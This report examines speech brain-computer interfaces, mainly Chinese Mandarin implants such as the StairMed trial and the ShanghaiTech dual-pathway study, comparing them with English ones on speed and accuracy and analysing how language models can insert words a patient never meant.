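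However, the study reconstructed sentences that people had heard, because its participants listened without trying to speak and the electrodes lay mainly over brain areas that process sound. It did not test a speech implant. The nine participants were epilepsy patients who spoke only English, and their recordings came from the University of California, San Francisco.

Each person contributed about 20 minutes of ECoG recordings. The researchers used 70% of this, about 14 minutes, to train that person's networks and kept 10% for the final test. About 14 minutes was enough because most of the system had already been trained on large collections of ordinary speech.

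#### How the two paths work

The acoustic path is designed to reproduce the sound of the voice. An LSTM network converts high-gamma activity into 50 sets of audio features a second, in the form used by Wav2Vec 2.0, a model trained on recorded speech. HiFi-GAN, another network, then turns these features into a sound wave. It was trained to produce audio that other networks, trained to detect its output, would classify as real recordings.

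The linguistic path is meant to get the words right. A Transformer converts the same brain activity into a sequence of word tokens, and Parler-TTS, a text-to-speech model, turns them into speech in a clean, generic voice.

The system merges the two paths by first using Whisper, a speech recogniser, to transcribe the linguistic path's speech. CosyVoice 2.0, a voice-cloning program, then converts the transcript to speech, using the acoustic path's output as its voice sample. The words in the final output have therefore passed through text, even though the system has a direct acoustic path.

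The researchers used Whisper to transcribe the audio and calculate a word error rate, and people rated the audio's quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also calculated R², which measured how closely the pattern of frequencies matched the original recording, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Output | Word error rate | Average rating | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic path alone | 74.6% | 2.88 | 0.79 |
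| Linguistic path alone | 17.7% | 4.82 | 0.63 |
| Both, merged by voice cloning | 18.9% | 3.96 | 0.82 |

The acoustic path reproduced the general sound of the speech but got about three words in four wrong. Merging the paths brought the sound closer to the original, but the words were no clearer than with the linguistic path alone. Listeners also preferred the linguistic path's generic voice. They even rated it above the original recordings, which scored 4.23, probably because those recordings are decades old and noisy.

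The R² scores are a poor measure of rhythm, because the researchers stretched or shortened each segment of speech to match the original before comparing the two. They also didn't test whether listeners could recognise a question or an emphasised word.

The acoustic path recovers the voice of whoever recorded the sentence, one of about 400 speakers in the collection. A patient would want their own voice, which cloning software can reproduce from an old recording, as the StairMed team's software does. The acoustic path would be useful to a patient mainly if it could convey intonation.

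#### What the reviewers questioned

eLife publishes its reviewers' comments, and the most important criticism was that models this good at generating speech might produce it with little help from the brain. In response, Li and colleagues fed the system random noise in place of brain signals, and it produced unintelligible babble. They then replaced half of each recording with noise in the acoustic path, and the sound got worse in that half only.

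They did not repeat this second test on the linguistic path because, they said, they had not trained any part of Parler-TTS. This reason is weak, since they had trained the Transformer that supplies its words, and the Transformer predicts each word from both the brain signals and the words it has already produced. Replacing half a recording with noise would have shown whether the Transformer generates a plausible ending when the signal stops.

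A reviewer also suspected that 20 minutes of data had led the networks to memorise words. The researchers found that 42% of the different words in the test did not appear in the training sentences. Familiar words made up 55.0% of the words in the best reconstructions and 51.9% in the worst, so memorising words can't explain much of the result. Another concern was that the models had already learned from the test sentences. Li and colleagues replied that they had trained the acoustic path's speech models on a separate collection and kept the test sentences out of CosyVoice's additional training.

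They were less convincing about what the acoustic path contributes. When a reviewer asked them to run CosyVoice on each path separately, they declined, saying it needs both a voice sample and a text. But they could have used any clean recording as the sample, and comparing the results would have shown how much the brain-derived sample added.

Both reviewers said the revised paper had resolved their concerns, but speed remained a problem. On a single graphics card, the system takes two to three times as long to generate speech as the speech lasts, so a four-second sentence would take 8 to 12 seconds.

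#### Which parts are language models?

ShanghaiTech University's *Dual-pathway framework overcomes the naturalness-intelligibility trade-off in reconstructing authentic speech* (2026) describes the study as using "AI foundation models", a term for large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In this paper, the term covers several kinds of software, and a press report could call any of them a "large model".

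Wav2Vec 2.0 and HiFi-GAN are speech models trained on audio, and they do not choose words. The LSTM and the Transformer are neural decoders with about 10 million parameters each, far fewer than an LLM has. Like an LLM, though, the Transformer also learns which words tend to follow others.

Parler-TTS and CosyVoice 2.0 are speech synthesisers, but the line between speech synthesisers and language models is blurred. Parler-TTS has about 880 million parameters, and Li and colleagues credit it with a kind of error correction. They suggest that if the brain signals leave it unclear whether a word was "sip" or "zip", the model will tend to produce whichever fits the sentence. CosyVoice's developers describe it as speech synthesis "with large language models". It uses language-model technology to work out how to pronounce words that other software has already chosen.

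None of these corrects the decoded text, as the LLM in the StairMed team's system does. A reviewer asked why Li and colleagues had not used a single model that handles both text and sound, such as Qwen3-Omni. They answered that such models are designed for conversation and that separate networks are easier to train on little data, but they did not test this.

#### Comparison with the American implants

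| | ShanghaiTech | Berkeley and San Francisco | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nine people listening to speech | One woman silently trying to speak | One man with ALS trying to speak |
| Delay | Computing takes two to three times as long as the speech | First sound within a second | About 25 milliseconds |
| Clarity | 18.9% of words wrong, judged by software | Similar to the group's previous system | Listeners understood almost 60% of words |
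| Language model | Knowledge of language built into the linguistic path | Not stated in the universities' account | None choosing the words |

The ShanghaiTech and Davis tests were very different, so their results can't be compared directly, though ShanghaiTech's error rate looks far better. Whisper was trained on a lot of English and may recover words that a person would miss. More importantly, hearing a clear recording produces a brain response timed to a known sound, while a paralysed person's attempt to speak produces no sound to match the brain signals to. To adapt the ShanghaiTech method for patients like Ann, researchers would have to generate artificial target speech, as the Californian team did, and make the system several times faster.

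### What Chinese firms have shown

NeuroXess demonstrated a talking digital avatar in late 2024, and Xinhua reported that the patient operated it "through speech". Qian and colleagues' system decoded characters, so the avatar was speaking text. Pandaily's later description of the company's work as "real-time Chinese speech synthesis" could wrongly suggest that the implant turned brain signals directly into sound.

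In the avatar demonstration, the system decoded 76.9% of the characters correctly. This figure measures decoding accuracy, not whether anyone could understand the avatar. The woman in the demonstration still had her own voice.

An avatar can make a system look more capable than it is, because a moving face or body doesn't have to reflect anything in the brain signals. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* describes an American system in which it did. Participants moved an avatar's body by attempting any of ten gestures, and their speech, limited to ten utterances, appeared as text below it. For NeuroXess's avatar, Qian and colleagues report only the accuracy of the decoded characters.

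Zhang reports in *China study turns brain activity into Mandarin, breaks language barrier* that a Huashan team also synthesised tonal Mandarin speech directly from brain activity, and that the speech was mostly clear and recognisable. Wu Jinsong, who led the team, later worked on the NeuroXess study. The firms have not announced a live version for patients who cannot speak.

The StairMed trial is the strongest Chinese demonstration of live audio so far, because the patient's speech is severely impaired. Words appear on the screen and are then spoken aloud, according to *脑机接口新技术帮渐冻症患者“说”话* (陈潇雨, 2026). She can also use a phone app to talk with her family, 江庆龄 reports. The team has not published the delay between her attempt to speak and the sound, or tested how well strangers understand the voice. It plans to include four patients in the trial.

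## How close is this to normal speaking speed?

A woman with ALS has produced text through a Chinese brain implant at about 110 characters a minute, according to the team that treated her. Mandarin speakers usually talk at about 150 to 300 characters a minute, so she reached between a third and three-quarters of normal speed. That was the speed of text output in a test, and conversation would be slower because she also has to check the text, fix mistakes and wait for the synthetic voice to finish.

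### What the speed figures measure

The shortest times in company announcements are usually the delay per syllable, which is how long the software takes to identify a syllable after receiving the brain signals. Pandaily gives this delay as 65 milliseconds for the NeuroXess system. If the system could produce a new syllable every 65 milliseconds, it would produce more than 900 characters a minute instead of the reported 49.6.

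A short delay also doesn't guarantee useful output. 吴 and 王 report that the 128-electrode Beinao-1 decoded each character in under 100 milliseconds. But after three hours of training it recognised only 34% of words from a set of 62, and this later rose only to 52%.

Characters per minute while decoding is a better guide, but this figure normally counts wrong characters along with right ones. It also leaves out the time a person spends thinking, checking and starting again. For a patient, the most useful measure covers the whole turn in a conversation:

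conversation speed = correct characters the listener receives ÷ minutes from the start of the turn to the end

Errors reduce this speed twice, because the patient has to remove a wrong character and then produce the right one. Suppose deleting a character takes as long as producing one and is equally reliable. The speed after corrections is then:

corrected speed = decoding speed × (2 × accuracy − 1)

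Qian and colleagues reported 56.7 characters a minute at 61.5% accuracy without a language model, and 49.7 at 73.1% with one. The raw speed was lower with the language model, but the speed after corrections was higher, at about 23 characters a minute compared with 13. The test was too small for these numbers to be precise, but they show why speed is hard to interpret without accuracy.

By the same rule, a patient using Beinao-1 at 52% accuracy would gain only about four correct words per hundred attempts. Such a patient would do better to leave the mistakes uncorrected and let the listener guess.

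### How fast is ordinary Mandarin?

李 and 王's figure of 150 characters a minute is a round number from a news story about the StairMed trial and is probably low for fluent speech. For *A Cross-Language Perspective on Speech Information Rate*, Pellegrino, Coupé and Marsico (2011) recorded people reading the same short texts in several languages. Their Mandarin speakers averaged 5.18 syllables a second, or about 310 a minute, not counting longer pauses. Everyday speech is slower overall because it includes pauses and hesitations.

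The 150 "words" a minute that Tao gave Xu may have come from English, for which it is a common estimate of speaking speed. If someone applied that number to Chinese characters without converting it, comparisons based on it make the implants look closer to normal speech than they are.

Pellegrino and colleagues' study also offers a way to convert. They estimated how much information each syllable carries, on a scale where Vietnamese scores 1. Mandarin scored 0.94 and English 0.91, so the same message takes about as many syllables in either language. English words average roughly one and a half syllables, and a Chinese character is nearly always one. Dividing characters by 1.5 therefore gives an approximate number of English words:

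- 80 characters a minute is about 53 English words.
- 110 characters a minute is about 73 English words.
- 150 English words a minute is about 225 characters.

This is only good enough for rough comparisons, since the length of words varies with the subject and the speaker.

Speeds measured in Chinese characters and English letters are not comparable. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an American implant that also reached 110 characters a minute, but those were keystrokes on an English keyboard and came to only 22 words. At the same character rate, the Chinese implant would convey more than three times as much.

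### The woman with two implants

The patient who reached 110 characters a minute is a 53-year-old former marathon runner surnamed Li. 江庆龄 reports that her speech became slurred and her arms weakened in 2024, and that doctors diagnosed her with ALS in 2025. By the time she joined the trial, her husband could understand only about a fifth of what she said, according to Inside BCI.

On 1 September 2026, surgeons at Huashan Hospital placed two of StairMed's wireless implants in the left side of a patient's brain. One implant records 256 channels from the area for speech movements, and the other records 256 from the area for tone. Both send data to a unit she wears. She was sitting up to eat by the fourth day and began training after a week.

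The team started with 500 everyday sentences, such as greetings. Linguists at Fudan University helped design and choose the material. The researchers then widened the range until Li was saying what she liked. After more than a month of training, they tested her on free expression with an open vocabulary, so the system could in principle output any Chinese character.

They announced the results at a press briefing on 26 November. The fullest account on the university's own website is a newspaper report, China Youth Daily's *意念成声！复旦团队汉语双靶点脑机接口系统取得阶段性成果* (2026). It gives two results:

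| How Li spoke | Characters a minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Making simple "ah" sounds as she tried to speak | About 80 | Over 95% |
| Silently | About 110 | Over 90% |

The system did not reach 95% accuracy and 110 characters a minute at the same time, though 江庆龄 could give that impression by including both accuracies but only the higher speed.

The meaning of "silently" is not entirely clear here. 江庆龄 writes that Li only has to try to say the words in her mind, while China Youth Daily describes her moving her lips slightly. She may have been mouthing the words without using her voice. The difference matters because people in the later stages of ALS may not be able to move their lips at all. A decoder trained on the brain signals behind small movements might still work for them, but Li's results don't establish that.

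The team has not explained why she was faster when she didn't use her voice. The most likely reason is that speaking aloud takes breath and control of the larynx, both of which ALS weakens. Mouthing or imagining the words avoids much of that effort.

Silent speech was faster but had about twice as many errors, roughly one character in ten instead of one in twenty. If the errors were independent, a ten-character sentence would have no errors about 60% of the time when Li used her voice and 35% of the time when she was silent. The real shares are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster when an LLM chooses whole words. Even if Li corrected every mistake, silent speech would be faster by the rule above, at about 88 characters a minute against 72. She might prefer it for chatting with her family, who can guess what a wrong character should be, and use her voice when talking to a doctor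 about medicines.

#### How strong is this evidence?

Li is one patient, and the team had not published a paper by early December 2026. The announcement leaves out how many sentences she produced, how long the test lasted and whether the timing included her pauses. Mao Ying, the president of Huashan Hospital, said the trial had provided initial confirmation that the technology was safe and effective. Results from one person's first two or three months can show that the method is possible, but not how often it would work or how long it would last.

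The accuracy figure is also hard to assess because the team has not said how it established what Li meant to say. Researchers can easily count errors when she reads a sentence from a screen. In free expression, only she knows the intended sentence, and her speech is too unclear to check against a recording. She may have confirmed each sentence afterwards or written it down by some other means. If she only judged whether the output was right, she may have let small errors pass.

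There are also reasons to take the result seriously. Li has the kind of impairment the implant is meant for, whereas most Mandarin studies have tested people with normal speech. She wasn't limited to a fixed set of words, and she had been using the system for only a short time. Lu Junfeng, one of the doctors leading the work, compared using it to learning to ride a bicycle and told 江庆龄 that he expected accuracy and fluency to improve as the training data grew.

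### How the Chinese results compare

The table puts the StairMed results beside other Mandarin figures. The accuracies for Yuan and colleagues are 100% minus the character error rate.

| System | Participants and task | Vocabulary | Characters a minute | Accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroXess, 2025 | One woman with epilepsy, reading aloud with pauses | Five test sentences | 49.7 | 73.1% | Paper |
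| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Seven epilepsy patients, speaking set sentences aloud | 22 or 31 test sentences | At most 20 | 64% on average, 85% for the best | Paper |
| Beinao-1, 2025 | One woman with ALS | 62 words | No figure | 52% | Announcement |
| 西湖灵犀, 2026 | Hospital patients, sentences of four to eight characters | 407 core syllables | 30 | Over 50% | Announcement |
| StairMed team, 2026 | One woman with ALS, using her voice | Open | About 80 | Over 95% | Announcement |
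| StairMed team, 2026 | The same woman, silent | Open | About 110 | Over 90% | Announcement |
| NeuroXess, May 2026 | One epilepsy patient | Unpublished | 300 | Unpublished | Announcement |

The two papers report lower speeds than StairMed and NeuroXess announced in 2026, but their decoders may be capable of higher speeds. Neither paper tested Mandarin at the pace of natural speech. At Yuan and colleagues' pace of three seconds per character, even a perfect decoder could produce only 20 characters a minute. The NeuroXess figure is an estimate based on the system's delays.

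NeuroXess's 300 characters a minute would require a very different decoder from the one in its paper. At that speed, each syllable lasts a fifth of a second. The published decoder analysed one second of brain activity for every syllable, a window that would hold about five syllables at the faster speed. A decoder for continuous speech would have to separate signals that overlap in time, because the mouth starts moving towards one sound before it has finished the last.

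An epilepsy patient with normal speech could produce syllables this fast, since the speed is close to the pace at which Pellegrino and colleagues' Mandarin speakers read aloud. With such a patient, the result would mean that the decoder had kept up with a fluent speaker. Someone with ALS might not be able to attempt syllables nearly that fast, and no decoder can identify syllables before the person attempts them. But if the software also completed phrases by prediction, it could display more characters than the patient had tried to say.

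Tao's earlier forecast of 300 "words" a minute has even less support, because he gave Xu no data or method for it. The measured result he gave on the same occasion came from a movement implant, which a paralysed man had used to control a computer at 5.2 bits per second. Xu's report equates that rate to selecting dozens of characters or commands a minute.

NeuroXess's more recent figure, 112 characters a minute at 94.7% accuracy without an LLM, is easier to believe because it is close to the StairMed team's result for silent speech and was reported with an accuracy rate. However, the two tests may have differed in ways that affect the results.

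### How fast are English speech implants?

English implants reached comparable speeds in 2023, but with many more mistakes. Stanford's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a system that decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS and got about 24% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The San Francisco team that works with Ann, the woman who cannot vocalise, reached 78 words a minute with a median error rate of 25%.

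In 2024, the Davis text decoder raised word accuracy to 97.5% in tests. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that the decoder's user communicated at about 32 words a minute in conversations where he set the pace. He had used the system for more than 248 hours of face-to-face and video conversation, according to 海峡都市报 (2025).

The strongest current evidence comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, whose participant is almost certainly the same man. Over nearly two years of everyday use, he averaged about 56 words a minute. When the researchers gave him sentences to say, the system got over 99% of the words right, again with a vocabulary of 125,000. In daily life, only he knew what he meant, so he rated the sentences himself and judged about 92% at least mostly correct. The difference between these scores is probably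 the best guide to how much laboratory accuracy can overstate a patient's everyday experience, although whole-sentence scores tend to be lower than single-word scores.

Scientific American also covers a 2026 result from BrainGate, an American research consortium. Participants attempted finger movements instead of trying to speak, and software worked out which key on a standard keyboard each movement would have pressed. One participant, who had a spinal cord injury but could still talk, typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. A second participant, who had ALS and could not speak, was slower.

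| Implant | English words a minute | Words wrong | Rough equivalent in Chinese characters a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 24% | 93 |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 117 |
| Davis, 2024 | About 32, in conversation | 2.5%, in tests | 48 |
| Long-term home use, 2025 | About 56, in daily life | Under 1%, in tests | 84 |
| BrainGate typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% | 33 |

The fastest system in the table, from 2023, reached 78 words a minute, but the more recent home system is the most useful. If the user corrected every error, the 2023 system's speed would fall to about 39 words a minute, while the home system's would fall only from 56 to about 55.

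Li's speed of 80 characters a minute is similar to the home user's everyday average after conversion, and her silent speed is higher. Her results suggest that Mandarin implants may be catching up with English ones, but the evidence for her speeds is much weaker. They come from a test after little more than a month of training, while the English figure is an average over nearly two years of daily life.

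Edward Chang, who leads the San Francisco work, told Scientific American that it was still unclear whether decoding finger movements or speech would work better. He thought signals from the motor cortex were easier to decode, while those from speech-related areas might be faster and more direct. A Mandarin speaker would also have to type several letters of Pinyin for most characters and then choose among homophones, so speech may have a larger advantage over typing in Chinese than in English.

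### Why conversation is slower than decoding

Suppose Li wants to tell a visitor 我今天想早点睡，你先回去吧 ("I want to sleep early today, you go on home"). Decoding the 12 characters at 80 characters a minute takes nine seconds. If she then spends four seconds checking the text and telling the system to speak, and the synthetic voice takes three seconds to read it, the whole turn lasts 16 seconds. Her conversation speed is 45 characters a minute, a little over half the decoding speed. Someone with normal speech would say the sentence in about three seconds.

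A decoder twice as fast would cut the turn only to 11.5 seconds, because the checking and the voice would take as long as before. As decoders improve, these other steps account for a growing share of the delay. A visitor sitting next to Li could save some time by reading the screen while she speaks, but someone on the phone would have to wait for the voice.

One mistake can slow her more than all of this. If a character is wrong and she repeats the whole sentence, the turn takes 29 seconds and her speed drops to about 25 characters a minute. At 95% accuracy, with independent errors, about 46% of 12-character sentences contain a mistake. Letting her replace a single word would help more than a modest increase in decoding speed.

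Most tests also leave out the time people take to decide what to say, find a word or change their minds, because participants copy sentences from a screen. In ordinary conversation, people often start replying within a fraction of a second of the other person finishing, partly because they plan their reply while listening. If someone needs ten seconds to answer, the others will often have moved on. Systems that turn brain signals directly into sound could shorten this wait, but listeners still miss too many of the words.

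The BrainGate typing system also takes time to prepare because it needs calibration before each use. Daniel Rubin, one of its researchers, compared this to tuning a musical instrument every day. Calibration doesn't lower the number of characters typed per minute, but a patient who needs to call for help at night can't wait for a technician to do it.

### What would change for someone who uses eye tracking?

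Many people who can neither speak nor use their hands type with their eyes. A camera follows their gaze as they select characters or words on a screen one at a time. According to China Youth Daily, these aids and ones that use scalp sensors usually allow fewer than 40 characters a minute. 李 and 王 put the fastest existing aid at about 50. According to Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again*, Stephen Hawking's computer allowed him only 10 to 15 words a minute, or roughly 15 to 22 Chinese characters.

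A faster system helps more with long messages than with stock phrases. An eye-tracking user can store "I want to drink water" and select it in a moment, so an implant would save little time. A 600-character story, however, takes at least 15 minutes at 40 characters a minute or less. At Li's test speeds it would take between five and a half and seven and a half minutes, if she didn't stop to make corrections. A fluent speaker might need less than three minutes.

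Speed could determine whether a person tells a story at all. Listeners may wait a few minutes for an anecdote but are likely to interrupt or guess the ending if it takes 15 minutes. "Communication speed matters, because being part of a conversation matters," Rubin told Scientific American. A user who attempts to speak can also look at the other person, while someone typing by eye has to look at the keyboard.

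Eye tracking has the great advantage of not requiring brain surgery, and the comparison may make the implant look better than it is. The figure of 40 characters a minute comes from ordinary use by many people, whereas Li's figures come from one closely supervised patient in a test. In a fairer study, the same patients would hold the same kinds of conversation with each device and be timed from start to finish, including corrections.

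## Could the language model put words in a patient's mouth?

Yes, because an LLM returns a fluent sentence whether the evidence from the brain is strong or weak, and readers can't tell which from the text. If software reads the sentence aloud in a copy of the patient's voice, listeners have even less reason to suspect a guess. Patients can catch many of these errors if the system lets them check, but this takes time. Researchers can also measure how much a system guesses, though the two most complete papers on decoding Mandarin sentences don't report the most direct test.

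### How one syllable changes the message

Suppose a patient tries to tell a nurse 我吃了十片药 ("I took ten pills"). "Ten" is *shi* and "four" is *si*, and the two initials are so similar that many people in southern China pronounce them alike. Say the decoder gives *shi* 55% and *si* 45% (these numbers are invented), and the language model rates "I took four pills" as twice as probable as "I took ten pills" because people usually take only a few pills. If the system gives both the decoder and the language model full weight, "four" scores 0.90 (0.45 × 2) and "ten" scores 0.55, so the nurse reads that the patient took four pills.

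The neural decoder produced the right answer, but the system dropped it because the message was unusual. Unusual messages are often the ones a patient most needs to get across.

The character error rate for this sentence is one in six, or 17%. It would be the same if the system had gotten "ten" right but written 要 ("want") instead of 药 ("medicine") at the end. Readers would spot that mistake at once, and listeners wouldn't notice it because the two characters sound identical. The error rate therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless misspelling from a dangerous misstatement.

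An LLM can reduce the number of wrong sentences while increasing the number that could mislead someone. Suppose a system without an LLM gets 20 sentences in 100 wrong, of which 16 are obvious nonsense and four read like normal Chinese. With an LLM, it gets only ten wrong, but eight of them read like normal Chinese. Researchers could measure this risk by showing the output to people who don't know what the patient meant and counting the wrong sentences they accept.

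Errors matter more when software acts on the text. Qian and colleagues designed their system to send emails and control smart-home devices as well as display sentences. When their participant used it to talk to a chatbot, the system decoded 65.4% of the characters correctly. A chatbot can give a sensible answer to an incorrectly decoded question, so its reply would not necessarily alert her to the mistake.

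### Taking the brain signal away

Switching off the language model shows what the neural decoder can do by itself. The opposite test keeps the language model running but removes the brain signals. If the output barely gets worse, it was coming mostly from the language model.

Researchers can test for this in several ways. The simplest is to feed the system random noise, but a network may behave oddly when its input looks nothing like brain activity. Shuffling avoids this problem by pairing each sentence with a real recording from a different sentence, so the only change is that the two no longer match. Researchers can also give the language model no recording, which shows what it would guess from context.

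Tests with sensors outside the head, which pick up much less about speech than implants do, showed why this matters. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined systems that try to turn electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, into text. The EEG came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained some models on the EEG and others on random numbers, then tested each model on both.

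Replacing real EEG with noise made almost no difference to the models' scores. A system built on BART, a pretrained language model, scored 13.7 on a measure of word overlap with the correct text when given real EEG and 13.9 when given noise. One built on T5, a similar model, scored only about a point higher with real EEG. While one participant was reading a lukewarm film review, a model produced text about someone's election to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

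Earlier studies had reported much better scores because their software supplied the correct previous word before the model predicted the next one. This practice, called teacher forcing, is normal in training, but a patient's device can't use it because nobody knows the correct words in advance. With teacher forcing, the BART system scored 39.3 on both EEG and noise. The practice remains a problem. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that several leading EEG systems relied on it because their output was otherwise too poor to assess.

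Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023) found in *BrainLLM* that brain scans made a real but small contribution to an LLM's output. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, to scan people reading or listening to text. They then gave the LLM the start of a passage and scans of a person's response to the next few words, and prompted it to generate those words. As a control, they shuffled the scans.

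In one example, a passage described shorter jackets as the cutting edge of wedding fashion for men. The LLM also described them as the cutting edge of fashion when given the right scan, but with a shuffled scan it wrote just as fluently that they were going out of style.

In the dataset with the strongest results, the model assigned a higher probability to the true words with the correct scans than with shuffled scans 78.9% of the time. But the share of wrong words fell only from 91.1% with shuffled scans to 89.2% with the correct ones. Human judges preferred the output from the correct scans in 48.4% of comparisons and the output from shuffled scans in 39.2%, and could not choose in the rest. When Ye and colleagues had the system reconstruct a ten-minute story without any starting text, it got about 92% of words wrong with brain scans and 96% without them.

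#### How far this applies to implants

Both studies are several years old, and neither tested an implant. With an implant, researchers can check the neural decoder's output before a language model processes it. At that stage, Qian and colleagues' decoder was far more accurate than chance. That accuracy can't come from a language model, so there is no reason to think that all the text from a good implant is invented.

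The risk for implants is that the language model supplies particular words, especially when a patient's signals are weak. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) points out that every high-performing speech implant depends heavily on knowledge of language. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) states that much of the progress in the Brain-to-Text competition came from language modelling instead of better use of the neural signals. That claim is hard to reconcile with the large gains Feghhi's and Zhang's teams got from better neural decoders, but it may be more accurate for earlier entries.

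Patients with the faintest signals are likely to be most at risk of having the language model output words they didn't intend, because their systems may have to rely more on the model, as Maghsoudi and colleagues found with imagined speech. Ye and colleagues found that brain data helped most when the true words were surprising to the LLM, although the correlation was weak. An unexpected message from a patient with a poor signal is therefore the hardest to decode correctly, because the language model is least likely to guess it and the brain recording provides little information to correct a wrong guess.

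#### What the Chinese studies tested

The ShanghaiTech study by Li and colleagues included a test with noise in place of brain signals, but it involved neither Mandarin nor attempted speech. In a separate test that could be confused with this one, the researchers added noise to the original speech recordings to get reference scores for sound quality. Those scores don't measure how much the system guessed.

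In the main text of their papers on Mandarin speech, neither Qian and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report running their language model on noise or shuffled recordings. Qian and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the language model, which is useful but doesn't show what the model would produce without usable brain signals. Because they built the model from the experiment's own sentences, it might well produce pieces of those sentences from noise. A noise test would show how many characters it could get right that way.

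Yuan and colleagues compared their neural decoder with chance by drawing random labels 5,000 times. This test shows that the decoder's output contained information about speech, but it doesn't show what the LLM writes when that output contains very little. Running the system on shuffled recordings would show this, and also how much the system gained from knowing each sentence's length and from using a word list made from the study's material.

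The study's supplementary tables already contain a rough version of this test, because they include the participants whose signals were too poor for the main comparison. When one of these people listened to speech, the decoder identified initials no better than chance. Comparing the LLM's sentences for such participants with the correct sentences would show how convincing its guesses are.

According to the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a missing control neither proves nor disproves that a system works. The same applies to the results that NeuroXess and the StairMed team announced in 2026 without a paper. They could run another simple test by recording a patient at rest and passing the signal through the complete system. The system should produce no text, and any sentence that appeared would come from the software, not the patient.

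### Catching the errors, and what it costs

The most obvious remedy is to ask the patient to approve each sentence before the voice reads it. In the earlier example of a 12-character sentence, this step lengthened the turn from 12 seconds to 16.

Asking only about doubtful sentences would be quicker. If the system paused for one sentence in four, the average would be 13 seconds. But this works only if the system can identify the doubtful sentences, and the probability the LLM assigns to a sentence is a poor guide. "I took four pills" is an ordinary sentence, so the LLM would give it a high probability even though the patient said something else. The warning has to come from the neural decoder, which gave *shi* and *si* almost equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues' LLM receives no probabilities from the decoder, so their design would have to send them to the display separately.

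Researchers would also need to check the confidence scores against real results. About nine in ten of the sentences that a system marks as 90% certain should be right. Otherwise the display could make patients and listeners trust errors more.

A system can also show alternatives. It would be better to show one sentence and offer a choice only where the evidence is close, here between 十 ("ten") and 四 ("four"), because several complete sentences would be a lot to read during a conversation. The patient could choose with an eye movement or by attempting to squeeze a hand. If each choice took two seconds, resolving one doubtful character would take less time than repeating the sentence. This fails when the correct word is missing from the choices, so the patient also needs a quick way to reject them all.

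Reducing the language model's weight takes no extra time while the patient is speaking. In the example with the pills, a weight of 0.2 instead of 1 would lower the score for "four" to about 0.52, and the decoder would choose "ten", which scores 0.55. But the lower weight would also leave more nonsense uncorrected. The patient would then have to spend time repairing it, or the listener would have to guess what the patient meant.

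Adapting the model to the patient's vocabulary avoids some of this trade-off. A general model may spell the name of a patient's daughter, 晓雯 (Xiaowen), as 小文, which sounds the same. It may also replace an uncommon medicine with an everyday word. Adding a list of the names of relatives, carers, medicines and places helps the model choose the right words without giving it more influence over the rest of the sentence. Someone has to collect and update the list, but that doesn't slow the conversation.

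CAFE, an American media company, reports that Smith, who uses a Neuralink implant, would like a personal LLM that "trains on my past writing and answers with my opinions and style". This could save a lot of effort in writing emails. It could also make it harder to express a new opinion, because a model trained on someone's past writing will assign a low probability to sentences that contradict it.

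#### Why a patient might accept the risk

A strong language model can prevent many more errors than it causes. In a 2021 implant study described in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, adding a language model reduced the median word error rate by 35 percentage points. Without it, the user would have had to repeat or correct far more of the text. Each new attempt can tire someone with ALS, and a listener may give up waiting.

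People who can't speak clearly already depend on others to guess what they mean. Relatives finish their sentences, sometimes wrongly, and a carer may stop listening once the message seems clear. If a system with a weak language model produced garbled text, listeners would still have to guess its meaning. An LLM could give a patient more control if it guessed correctly more often than a tired relative does, and if the patient could see and reject its guesses.

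Patients may reasonably want different settings for different conversations. Someone joking with friends might want the fastest output and accept an occasional wrong word, then switch on confirmation before discussing medicines. A fixed setting chosen by the manufacturer would suit only one of these situations.

#### When is a sentence the patient's own?

Most people would accept that a text message is theirs even if the phone suggested some of the words, because they saw it and pressed send. By the same reasoning, a sentence from an implant is arguably the patient's if they read and approved it. If the system speaks automatically, the patient may have attempted a sentence without agreeing to the words that came out. Shenderuk-Zhidkov (2026) warns that LLMs placed between neural data and its use in society could erode people's agency. The danger is greatest when the user has no practical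 way to object.

For medical and legal decisions, even an approved sentence may not be enough. A patient might try to say 我不想上呼吸机 ("I don't want to go on a ventilator"). If the system misses the second syllable, 不 ("not"), the character error rate is only 14%, but the result is a fluent request for the treatment the patient meant to refuse. A doctor could guard against this by asking the question again in the opposite form and having the patient answer yes or no with an eye movement, which doesn't require an LLM. This takes longer, but few patients need to make such decisions every day.

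### Words the patient never meant to share

An implant might also reveal something a person thought but did not want to say, even if it decoded the words accurately.

Researchers once had some reason to think this unlikely. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* cites evidence that imagined speech only weakly activates the brain's plans for moving the mouth, the signals most speech implants use. A decoder based on those plans should therefore respond mostly to deliberate attempts to speak.

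Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found a closer connection. They studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, three with ALS and one who had had a brainstem stroke. Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech but weaker. The researchers decoded imagined sentences in real time with three participants. The system got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which they tested on two participants.

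The participants preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech at better than chance levels, so a system could detect private words even if its designers did not intend it to.

To test this, the researchers asked two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to use inner speech. The decoded numbers tended to rise as each person counted. An ordinary language model could have produced this pattern itself, since "three" often follows "two" in text. The researchers therefore used a model that allowed only numbers and treated each as independent of the last, so the rising sequence must have come from the brain signals.

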